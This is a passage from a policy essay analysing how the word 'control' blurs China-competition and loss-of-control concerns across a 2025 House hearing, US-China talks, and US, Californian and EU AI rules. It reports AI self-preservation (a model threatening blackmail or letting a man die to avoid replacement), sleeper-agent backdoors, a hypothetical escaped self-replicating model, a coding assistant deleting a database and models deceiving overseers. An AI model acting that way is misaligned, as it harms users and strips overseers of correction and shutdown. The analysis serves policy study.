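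Even Bessent's version isn't clear about how much human involvement is necessary. He referred first to "any" military decisions and then to "major" military operations. A rule covering any military decision would go further than the Pentagon's directive, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons, while a rule covering only major operations might change very little. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports broader "minimum guardrails", but this is a news aggregator's summary, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent used the phrase.

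The competition for chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

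By early December the governments had held one round of AI talks as part of a trade negotiation and agreed to create a channel for serious incidents. A second round was due in November, but neither Bessent's comments after Shenzhen nor Yang and Wang's report mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is the most practical result, but the governments haven't publicly settled what it is for. Bessent wanted either side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an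 alert.

Suppose an American model escapes and copies itself to servers around the world, including some in China. Warning China quickly would help Chinese engineers find the copies and shut them down, as an alignment researcher would want. The warning would also tell Beijing what the model could do and where to look for its weights, and a China hawk would call that losing control of the model.

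## Did the speakers at the June 2025 House hearing agree?

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Almost every speaker wanted America to stay ahead of China, and many also wanted AI to be safe. They largely agreed on measures against China, such as denying it advanced chips. They agreed much less about whether an American AI system could itself be dangerous, and this was easy to miss because they used the same words.

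The witnesses were Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, and Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank.

### A test for apparent agreement

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), describes a way to check whether people are arguing about facts or only about words. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People who already know how the man and the squirrel moved have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

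Chalmers calls his test the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed word, then look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute is at least partly about facts; if they can't, it was probably about the word. He makes an exception for words that express very basic ideas, such as "good", because people who give up such a word may have no other way to state their disagreement. "Control" isn't that basic, since people can talk instead about who owns a machine or who can switch it off.

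Chalmers mentions only in passing the opposite case, "mere verbal agreement", in which people accept the same sentence because they understand a key word differently. The same method works with a small change. We ban the word, restate what each person meant, and ask whether each would accept the other's version.

He offers this as a rule of thumb, and the result depends on the speaker as well as the sentence. It is also hard to apply to a hearing, because nobody asks the speakers to restate anything, so a reader has to work out what they meant from the rest of what they said. Members had five minutes each, so a witness who let a remark pass may simply have run out of time.

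### "Control" without the word

Here are seven uses of "control" from the hearing, with the same claims restated.

| Speaker | Phrase | Without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | AI "broken loose from human control" | Machines act on their own and people can't stop them |
| Mahnken | The party's "control over Chinese society" | China's government watches and directs its citizens |
| Clark | "Careful testing and control" | A company looks for dangerous abilities in its model and limits their use |
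| Clark | "Control the flow of compute" | The US government keeps chips out of China |
| Beall | Systems "that human beings may lose control of" | People can no longer direct or stop very advanced AI |
| Beall | "Who is controlling the chips?" | Which company or government runs the data centre? |
| Tokuda | "Loss of control by any nation-state" | A government can't direct or stop its own AI |

(The official transcript credits the question about chips to Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, apparently by mistake, since it is part of the answer to a question Johnson had just asked.)

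Clark used "control" in two senses. In his opening remarks, he described testing and control as Anthropic's way of keeping people from using its models to make weapons. When Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked about selling chips to China, control meant stopping the shipments. Clark later told the chairman, John Moolenaar, that America would have "no ability to control" computing power once it reached China. Either kind of control can succeed while the other fails. For example, a perfect embargo on chips would not stop an American model from blackmailing people.

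Clark's prepared testimony separated misuse from what he called accident risks, in which a system does something its creators didn't intend. But most of the test results in it were about abilities and misuse. Anthropic had asked models 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. These tests didn't measure whether a model would resist its own developers. Representative Haley Stevens later wrote to Clark that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, although the Claude 4 models had answered about half of them. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied with the same figures and added that the R1 models didn't create materially new national-security risks.

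In his written *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) used "control" only once, for the party's power over Chinese society. He said America could fail in two ways, by slowing down out of fear or by letting China take American innovations and data. He didn't mention AI that nobody can direct.

### A film about machines and a warning about China

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, moved from the danger of rogue AI to the danger of China within a few sentences of his opening statement. He played a clip he said was from *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight "a rogue AI army". He called the army a form of AGI, then warned that China was doing all it could "to dominate AGI, which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us".

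His "which" could refer to AGI or to China, so he could be warning that a machine that takes orders from nobody will spy on Americans, or that China's government will use obedient machines to do it. These fears are hard to reconcile, since an AI army that nobody controlled would be no use to Beijing. Someone who held either fear could have agreed with the sentence.

Krishnamoorthi's proposals were clearer. His proposed ban on Chinese and Russian models in federal agencies was aimed at foreign governments. He was also working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", which is much closer to the alignment researchers' position. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with the aim but pointed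 out that nobody knows how to make AGI meet either requirement.

During his questioning, Krishnamoorthi described an Anthropic experiment in which an AI named Alex could avoid being replaced by letting a man named Kyle die. He asked whether Alex had chosen to save itself. Clark talked about extreme circumstances and the need for research, but when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, he answered, "Correct." Neither of them mentioned China in this exchange. Krishnamoorthi evidently had both fears, but he merged them only in his opening statement.

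People who followed the hearing through the news may have heard of only one. Fox Business quoted his warning about China and AGI and his remark that the "nightmare scenario" should wake Congress up, but left out the film, so its readers would have taken the nightmare to be Chinese dominance.

### From blackmail to sleeper agents

Clark had told the committee about the test in which Claude Opus 4, facing replacement, sometimes threatened to reveal an executive's affair. He said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post explained that some people found one version of the experiment especially worrying because the AI resisted even when its replacement would have the same goals. A system that cared only about finishing its job should have been willing to let such a replacement do it. The reader took this as a sign that models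 pick up a wish to survive during training.

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could "turn on" him and use his banking data. Clark said he shouldn't, because American companies study this behaviour and publish what they find, increasingly in partnership with the government. He said severe risks could come from Chinese models, because Americans wouldn't know if the same thing happened there.

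Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown how someone could plant such a "sleeper agent", and that one of the company's teams would need about a month to check a single model for this behavior.

The discussion had moved from a model that harmed someone without being told to, to one that harms someone because a person secretly arranged it. In the second case, someone still controls the AI. Dunn had some reason to put the two together, because in both cases the computer's owner sees software that seemed to work for him working against him. But the two problems need different remedies. Removing every Chinese model from American computers would remove any sleeper agents inside those models, but it would not affect Claude.

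Clark's reassurance was also weaker than it sounded. He had said in his opening remarks that "we can manage this at home", but his answer to Dunn suggested that this meant companies would test their models and publish the results. Americans would then learn about a dangerous American model as long as companies kept publishing, but they might still have no way to fix it. In his written testimony, Clark drew another lesson from the sleeper-agent research, that some risks are hard to test for and the country therefore needs AI developers it can trust. That conclusion favors his own company, which has a reputation for caution.

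Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Mowshowitz thought it was right not to worry yet, but he didn't think Clark had explained why.

### Moran's red line

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gave one of the best descriptions of modern AI at the hearing. He said programmers used to write each rule that software followed, whereas an AI system effectively writes its own. He expected systems to conduct their own research soon, and to solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked how America could "best harness" this ability while making sure Chinese systems didn't get it.

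Moran then asked for the red line that China must not cross. Beall said that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and compared the work to alchemy. He drew the line at an AGI-level system that could build its own successors, because that was where "the danger starts", and he wanted the government to be testing systems by then. Moran said, "I absolutely agree." He said the line reminded him of when America became a superpower, and that the country had to win the race.

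Without the term "red line", Moran was claiming that China must not build AI that designs its own successors, and Beall that such AI is dangerous. Beall would probably accept Moran's claim too, since he wanted to slow China down. It is less clear that Moran would accept Beall's, because although he had some worry about control, he had just asked how America could use the same technology. Both thought that automated AI research would be a turning point and that it would be bad for China to get there. They did not agree, at least not explicitly, that it would be dangerous for America to get there. If an American laboratory got there first, Moran could call it a victory, even though the danger Beall described would have begun.

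*You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (2025), a forum post from that week, praised Moran for explaining the risks of automated research and the danger of letting China achieve it. The summary is fair but omits what he wanted America to do with the technology. That omission matters more now that Anthropic says Claude is speeding up work on its next model, because the first company to reach Beall's line could easily be American.

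Clark tried to connect the two views. He said nobody would want an AI that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor, so America had to work on the safety of automated research, "or else, you will lose the race". It is unclear whether he meant losing to China or to the AI. If he meant China, the argument needs another step, because a Chinese laboratory might win by skipping this work. If he meant that everyone would lose to the AI, a hawk and an alignment researcher could agree with him for different reasons.

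### Races with and without a winner

Beall had tried to prevent this confusion by separating the race with China from the race towards superintelligence. His written statement was blunter than his speech. Beall (2025) wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and might require a treaty. In his speech, he made neither claim. He promised to explain how to "assure American victory" and mentioned a possible discussion with Beijing about guardrails, if the two countries could find ways to verify them.

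In his speech, but not in his written statement, he warned that people "may lose control of" very advanced AI and asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk. He left out of the speech the written statement's claim that the second race had no winner.

Johnson's summary of Beall's warning a little later is probably the clearest misunderstanding in the committee's transcript. Beall had said that the world could face a crisis if "any Nation", particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence. Johnson restated this as a warning that losing the race could trigger a global crisis. "Okay. I get it," he said. "We have got to win." He then asked about the location of data centres, and Beall answered without correcting the summary.

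Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, went further. He compared the race for superintelligence to the race for the atomic bomb, and said that the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower that "will set the rules for the rest of the world". Beall thought that any country that built it under present conditions could bring disaster on everyone, including itself. This is a large disagreement about facts, but the word "race" made the two sound as though they were discussing the same contest. Torres put his question to Clark, who talked about how the Manhattan Project differed from private companies and why America needed more energy and chips, and nobody asked whether a country could set the rules with a superintelligence it couldn't direct.

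### Does safety slow America down?

Johnson also raised an apparent disagreement between Clark and Mahnken, though the wording may have exaggerated it. He told Clark that safety and speed were "conflicting values". Clark disagreed, saying that people buy cars partly because they have airbags and seat belts, and that American AI companies could likewise sell more by being safer. Johnson said he wanted to believe this, then asked Mahnken whether too much attention to safety could slow America down. Mahnken twice answered "Absolutely". He feared that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong, and suspected that nobody in China was having the same conversation.

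Without the word "safety", Clark would have said that reliable products sell better, and Mahnken would have said that a country can waste time worrying. Both claims can be true, so each man could have accepted the other's without giving up his own. Mahnken's suspicion about China was less sound, since Chinese companies had pledged to test their models six months before the hearing, and Framework 2.0 came out within three months after it.

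The car comparison also works better for some risks than for others. An airbag protects the person who pays for it. If an AI system escaped, most of the damage would fall on people who had never bought it, so customers would have less reason to pay for prevention. Mowshowitz thought Clark was broadly right about present models, but expected much more serious trade-offs later. Clark had said only that there was no trade-off "so far". Near the end of the hearing, he seemed to acknowledge the trade-off he had denied to Johnson. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about mandatory outside checks for some high-risk uses, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

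Nobody asked Clark or Mahnken the more useful question of whether America should hold back a powerful model that had failed a test for loss of control, even if China was about to release one as powerful. Krishnamoorthi's opening statement implies that America should.

Beall offered a way around the problem in an earlier exchange with Representative Darin LaHood about state AI laws. He said the two countries' "relative velocity" was what mattered, so America could keep its lead by slowing China as well as by speeding up. He also thought modest federal rules could prevent a serious accident and the harsh regulation that would follow, as he believed it had with nuclear power. These arguments give hawks a reason to accept some caution and alignment researchers a reason to support export controls.

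It depends on how much time the controls can gain. Mahnken supported them but expected China to improve anyway, so the extra time might be short. He had also described China as a "fast follower" that builds on other countries' inventions. Mowshowitz pointed out that if so, going faster may not help much either, because China will go faster too.

### Norms, tests and weapons

Midway through the hearing, Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, said he was glad that all three witnesses agreed the country needed "norms" for AI. He wanted something like the Geneva Conventions. He wasn't worried about Americans following it and said "the concern is China."

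When Moulton asked for the details, Mahnken and Beall gave answers that had little in common. Mahnken said that such an agreement was a long way off and that America should first lead its allies towards a democratic approach. Beall listed three areas where America needed to know what it wanted: AI that could upset the balance between nuclear powers by inventing new missiles or defences, weapons that kill autonomously, and superintelligence, which he said could be as far above people as people are above snails. Moulton's time ran out before Beall could say what a rule on superintelligence would require.

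Clark answered in writing in September. For military AI, he wanted people involved in high-risk decisions and more openness about what advanced models can do. Moulton had also asked how America could bring such norms about, and Clark listed stronger export controls first. He argued that by preserving America's lead, the controls would improve its bargaining position. That may be right, but a Chinese negotiator would be unlikely to see a chip embargo as a shared norm.

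"Testing" had even wider support at the hearing. Beall wanted classified tests for loss of control and "weaponization". Clark wanted federal tests for national-security risks and for behaviour like the blackmail. But he told Khanna that the existing voluntary agreements covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks, which are mostly dangers of misuse. Clark wrote in his testimony that Anthropic kept full autonomy over whether to release a model, whatever the testers found. So the speakers might all have voted for more testing without agreeing on what to test for or what should happen to a model that failed. Clark thought it was too early to make testing mandatory, and hoped to have standard tests within a year. Mowshowitz, who wanted him to say yes to mandatory testing, called the answer "super frustrating".

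Beall did object to the word "misuse". He thanked Representative Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, for saying "weaponize" instead, because people would then "know exactly what we are talking about". Hinson had been talking about China stealing American inventions and using them against American industry. Beall went on to talk about "weaponizable AI systems", meaning models too dangerous for companies to publish openly. If a Chinese company copied an ordinary factory robot and took the market, the robot could be weaponized in Hinson's sense but not in Beall's. They could still agree to stop sending China powerful models, which is perhaps why neither of them noticed the difference.

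### Tokuda's question

Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, separated the two dangers most clearly. She first called the AI race "a race for control and governance", which could refer to either danger. She then clarified what she meant by asking whether Americans should worry that China or Russia might lose control of their own advanced systems, and whether that could affect the whole world even if America managed its own systems well. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that every country would have to deal with.

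Her questions easily pass Chalmers's test because they barely depend on the word "control". She asked whether a system could stop obeying the government that had it, whether other countries would suffer, and whether the system might become a power of its own. She specified who might lose control and to what. A hawk could not have answered her by saying that America must stay ahead, because her last question also applied to the leading country. The second question is factual, and an alliance between hawks and alignment researchers depends heavily on the answer.

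Tokuda asked this question when her time was almost gone, after asking about agency budgets and who should pay for power grids, so she requested written answers from the witnesses. The transcript has a heading for those answers but no text under it. Clark's written replies of 10 September are to Moulton and Stevens and don't address her question. If Beall or Mahnken answered her, their replies aren't in the transcript.

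Mahnken had raised a related risk when he told Dunn that Chinese commanders might "let the algorithms do the deciding for them". Representative Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, said that China had tested a system that could generate 10,000 battle plans in under a minute. Mahnken replied that he mainly feared that Chinese leaders would delude themselves about what AI could do, which might be a way "to not win a war but get into a war". In this case, people let AI make too many of their decisions, even though it has neither escaped nor been acquired by a rival. Alignment researchers would count this as one way of losing control gradually. Mahnken presented it as a Chinese weakness, but Nunn answered that America faced the same challenge.

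### Was the hearing a breakthrough?

Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called the hearing "the most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Wildeford cited the film clip, Dunn's questions about blackmail and sleeper agents, and Moran's account of how AI differs from ordinary software. *Transformer's Washington is waking up to AGI* was also hopeful, describing a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", though its writer admitted this might be wishful thinking.

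Mowshowitz was more reserved. He thought most of the hearing took for granted that what mattered was democracy against authoritarianism and whether America won. He praised some excellent questions and concluded that "It's a start," though the conversation was not where he had wanted it to be in 2025.

Earlier hearings partly support Wildeford's claim. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI talked mainly about building AI faster, so the June hearing was a marked change from the month before. But *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, also quotes Wildeford's account of Altman's testimony when Joe Biden was president. That discussion was mainly about how to rein in AI, and Altman proposed an agency that could license powerful systems and revoke those licences. This makes "in history" hard to accept if seriousness includes a willingness to regulate, though it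 is more plausible if seriousness means talking openly about machines that might escape human direction.

Only four of the 14 members who spoke raised the possibility of AI acting outside human direction: Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Moran and Tokuda. The others talked about subjects such as China, energy, jobs, state laws and social media. Of the four, Krishnamoorthi and Moran each combined that concern with a warning about China, and Dunn turned to Chinese models after Clark did. Only Tokuda asked explicitly about the possibility of any country, including the United States, losing control of AI.

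Mowshowitz blamed Clark for part of this. He thought Clark had said many helpful things but had repeatedly "pulled back from the brink", and that Anthropic knew the situation was worse than it was telling Congress. The last claim is a guess about motive. But Clark had an obvious reason for caution, because Hinson had asked him about possible conflicts of interest, mentioning his colleagues' past roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark replied that Anthropic had a simple goal, to win the race and make technology that people could rely on. Everyone on the committee could accept that answer, whichever danger they had in mind.

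Beall was franker at the end, when Khanna asked about jobs. He feared a future in which people were "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable", and said that promises of a digital utopia where people live on a universal basic income made him think of the gulag. Wildeford counted this loss of work as a third problem, alongside competition with China and the survival of humanity. People could become unemployable even if every AI system obeyed its owner and every owner was American.

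A House roundtable in April 2026 also discussed fears of destruction, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). But *What Washington Says About AGI*, a survey that used one AI model to collect politicians' public statements and another to score them, found that few members of Congress had said anything that took AGI seriously. Those few were not divided by ideology. The survey's author warned that the scores were subjective and noisy, but they suggest that the four members who talked about uncontrolled AI in June 2025 were unusual in Congress as well as on their committee.

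## How do reports, bills and executive orders define control?

Few of the American texts that shaped this debate define "control." Witnesses at a hearing can leave the word vague because they have only minutes to speak, but people who draft laws and official reports have months, and a court or an auditor may later have to apply their wording.

Two cases help show what each text covers. In the first, Chinese spies copy an obedient American model. In the second, an American model escapes the control of its developer's staff.

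### Gladstone AI's action plan

In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI to study the dangers of advanced AI. The company interviewed more than 200 people and delivered *Defense in Depth*, an action plan for the government, in February 2024. Mark Beall wrote it with the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris. The plan includes a notice that it does not represent the department's views.

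The three men divided the catastrophic risks into "weaponization" and "loss of control". Weaponization meant people using AI to do harm on a huge scale, for example with cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Loss of control meant that nobody could direct a very capable system, which might resist being switched off or having its goals changed. The stolen model belongs under weaponization and the escaped one under loss of control. Beall still distinguished between the two risks at the June 2025 hearing.

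The plan proposed other kinds of control as remedies. A new federal agency would license the training of models above a set amount of computing power, and the government would consider tighter controls on chip exports. Officials would control companies in the hope that the companies would control their models. The federal government adopted little of this. Congress didn't create the agency, and in January 2025 President Trump rescinded a Biden order that had required developers to report their largest training runs to the government.

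A few months later, Harris and Harris (2025) returned to the subject in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, which considers what the United States would need to build superintelligence in a secure national programme. The report has separate headings for "Export controls" and "AI control", 13 pages apart, and a part on "The chain of command". The separate headings show that keeping chips from China is a different task from making the finished system obedient.

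### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The idea of a national programme had come from a more hawkish body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security. The first recommendation it made in November 2024 was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give the project its highest priority rating for supplies.

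The recommendation doesn't define control or mention that a system might escape it. The word "acquiring" suggests that whoever has AGI also controls it. America would lose the lead it had paid for if spies copied the model, but the programme would have met its stated goal even if the model then escaped from the laboratory. The comparison with the atomic bomb makes this gap easy to miss, because a bomb can't escape on its own.

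The commission's description of AGI also covers superintelligence: a system at least as good as people across all cognitive domains that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The commissioners therefore recommended racing to build the kind of system that alignment researchers most doubt anyone could control, and nothing in the recommendation suggests that they had considered this problem.

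*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a paper from July 2025, covers some of what the earlier documents left out. It recommends a team, separate from the people managing the risks, to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. Another division would prepare for a rival's AGI, the theft of model weights, the discovery of unacceptable risks, and attempts by insiders to seize power. The first two are the hawks' main fears, but the last two would remain dangers even if China dropped out of the race.

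When the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, it also compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up scientific research, a much more modest goal than the one the commission proposed.

### Two reasons for sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argued against a Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected that if one state sought dominance by building superintelligence, rivals would sabotage its project by hacking it or, in the extreme case, attacking its data centres. They named this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and likened it to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

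The argument uses both meanings of losing control. If the state loses control of its superintelligence, the system endangers every country, but if the state keeps control, it can dominate the others. Its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the dangers separately, and their account of lost control includes gradual dependence on AI, escaped agents and AI that improves itself too fast for people to follow. But people can support the policy without saying which danger they fear. A hawk could support sabotaging a Chinese project because the project might succeed, while an alignment researcher could support it because the developers might lose control of their AI. The two would agree about the Chinese project but disagree if somebody applied the same reasoning to an American one.

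The Center for AI Safety, best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, has made similar recommendations in looser wording. It urged America and its allies to deter competitors from "destabilizing AI projects", which could mean projects that work too well or projects that nobody can steer. It also suggested "potentially repositioning the AI Safety Institute to focus on export control enforcement". The institute's staff would then have policed chip exports instead of testing whether American models obey people.

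### Two American definitions

On 29 September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the AI safety law SB 53. The same day, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Both texts use "loss of control" in the researchers' sense, but the bill would apply it to a chatbot that broke a rule, while the law applies it only to events that hurt people.

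Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test the most advanced models before release. A developer that released one without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Their bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that acts against its instructions, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers didn't intend, or "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". Any one of these meets the definition, and most require no damage.

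By that definition, a loss of control occurred when the coding assistant wiped a company's database, though Apollo Research would call the incident a deviation. Such a broad definition is less of a problem in a testing programme than it would be in an emergency plan, because testers want to hear about small failures. But officials would need another way to distinguish disasters from minor failures, such as a chatbot ignoring an instruction.

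The senators listed weaponization by a foreign adversary as a separate kind of incident, much as Gladstone had. They also defined artificial superintelligence, partly by its potential to change itself in ways that could get around human control. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

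SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of these developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

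This wording refers to evasion by the model itself, so it doesn't cover spies who copy an obedient model, even though they have evaded its developer's security.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The law doesn't define loss of control, so a developer has to decide whether an injury came from loss of control or an ordinary fault. Theft of model weights is also a critical incident, but only if it leads to death or injury. This leaves out the main danger for a China hawk, because a Chinese agency could copy a company's best model without triggering the duty if nobody was hurt.

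The law sets a lower threshold for deception. If a model deceives its own developer to get past controls or monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, provided that the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. Mythos 5's attempt to trick a software maintainer would probably fall outside this rule too, because the maintainer wasn't the model's developer.

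In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws such as SB 53, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its opening sentence links American leadership in AI to "national and economic security and dominance across many domains", which is security in the hawks' sense. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the federal government can challenge one in court.

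California's undefined term could also end up in federal law if Congress copied the state's wording. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the proposal appeared in the same week as a draft Great American AI Act from a Republican and a Democrat in the House.

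### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the clearest definition of the three. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the safety and security chapter, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. Under its definition, which Apollo's researchers compared with others, "humans" can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

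"Humans" could be people of any nationality, so if Chinese spies can direct, modify and shut down a model they stole, humans haven't lost control of it. The code covers such theft under security, where companies must say which attackers they are protecting their models from.

The security rules also cover insiders who might steal or sabotage a model and, unusually, count the model itself as a possible insider that could smuggle out its own weights. Preventing the theft that China hawks fear therefore requires some of the same measures as preventing the escape that alignment researchers fear.

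Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that provide the most capable models, whether or not they sign. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later. Because companies use the definition to assess risks before any harm has occurred, it needs no threshold for deaths or damage.

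### Control and security in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the AI Race*, on 23 July 2025. The House Science Committee (2026) summarised its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, all meant to advance American dominance. Most of the plan is written for China hawks.

"Control" appears in both senses. Under the diplomacy and security pillar, officials promised to enforce export controls on chips and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Under the innovation pillar, they called for breakthroughs in AI "interpretability, control, and robustness". They admitted that nobody understands the inner workings of advanced models well, and said this makes the models hard to trust in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme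 to improve this.

The plan defines neither use, but the context usually makes the meaning clear. It is harder to tell how much the White House worried about a model that resists its operators. The White House justified research on control by saying that unpredictable systems are less useful to the armed forces. An alignment researcher could accept the funding and do the same experiments for a different reason.

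The plan mostly uses "secure" to mean protected from outsiders. It calls for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, and for "secure-by-design" systems that can withstand attacks such as data poisoning. The research on control would better cover a model that turned against its operators without an attacker's involvement.

Another order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed in June 2026. In it, Trump refused to hold back the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for members of Congress, the order told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models to the government, make it easier to hire cybersecurity specialists, and prioritize prosecuting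 cybercrimes committed with AI.

The "controlling" in that title refers to the government's influence over companies, which take part voluntarily, and over criminals. It has little to do with keeping chips from China or stopping a model that doesn't follow instructions.

### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

Three months later, on 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, traces the idea to a speech at the United Nations the week before, in which Trump argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on his social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

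The order gave the new name, Super Intelligence, to everything that American law already called AI. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which includes spam filters.

Researchers use almost the same word for AI that far exceeds people, and some define it by the danger it poses. The If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building such systems, has a draft treaty to ban them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

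These definitions differ in the level of ability and in who sets the objectives. The American statute assumes that people set a system's objectives, while alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue objectives nobody set. Read very literally, the statute might not cover a system that had abandoned its instructions. A lawyer would probably answer that somebody had given the system a goal at the start, but Congress plainly wrote the definition with tools in mind.

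In the week of the latest reports, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes his aim to "control this exploding and dangerous technology". His use of "superintelligence" conflicts with the order's vocabulary, under which the ban would cover even spam filters.

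Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubting that humanity could stay in control of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The same official would also struggle to describe this fear, because the order already uses the obvious name for such a system to mean something else.

The federal government now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for much more than plans about superintelligence. The State Department describes Pax Silica, an agreement on supply chains, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". The Energy Department announced Genesis Mission awards for "Super Intelligence for science", although half of the 12 projects listed from one of its offices have "AI" in their names. The White House is running a Super Intelligence competition for children.

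Some politicians have refused to adopt the new name. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a model at or near superintelligence, which would preserve the researchers' meaning. Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy. But on 4 December he also said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", so he may not see the name only as praise.

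The order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the old one. That period ended in late November, but Giella still gave the old definition on 6 December. If the new definition requires abilities beyond those of people, most of the software that agencies have just renamed won't qualify, but without that requirement the confusion could become part of the statute.

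### The accord's "internal controls"

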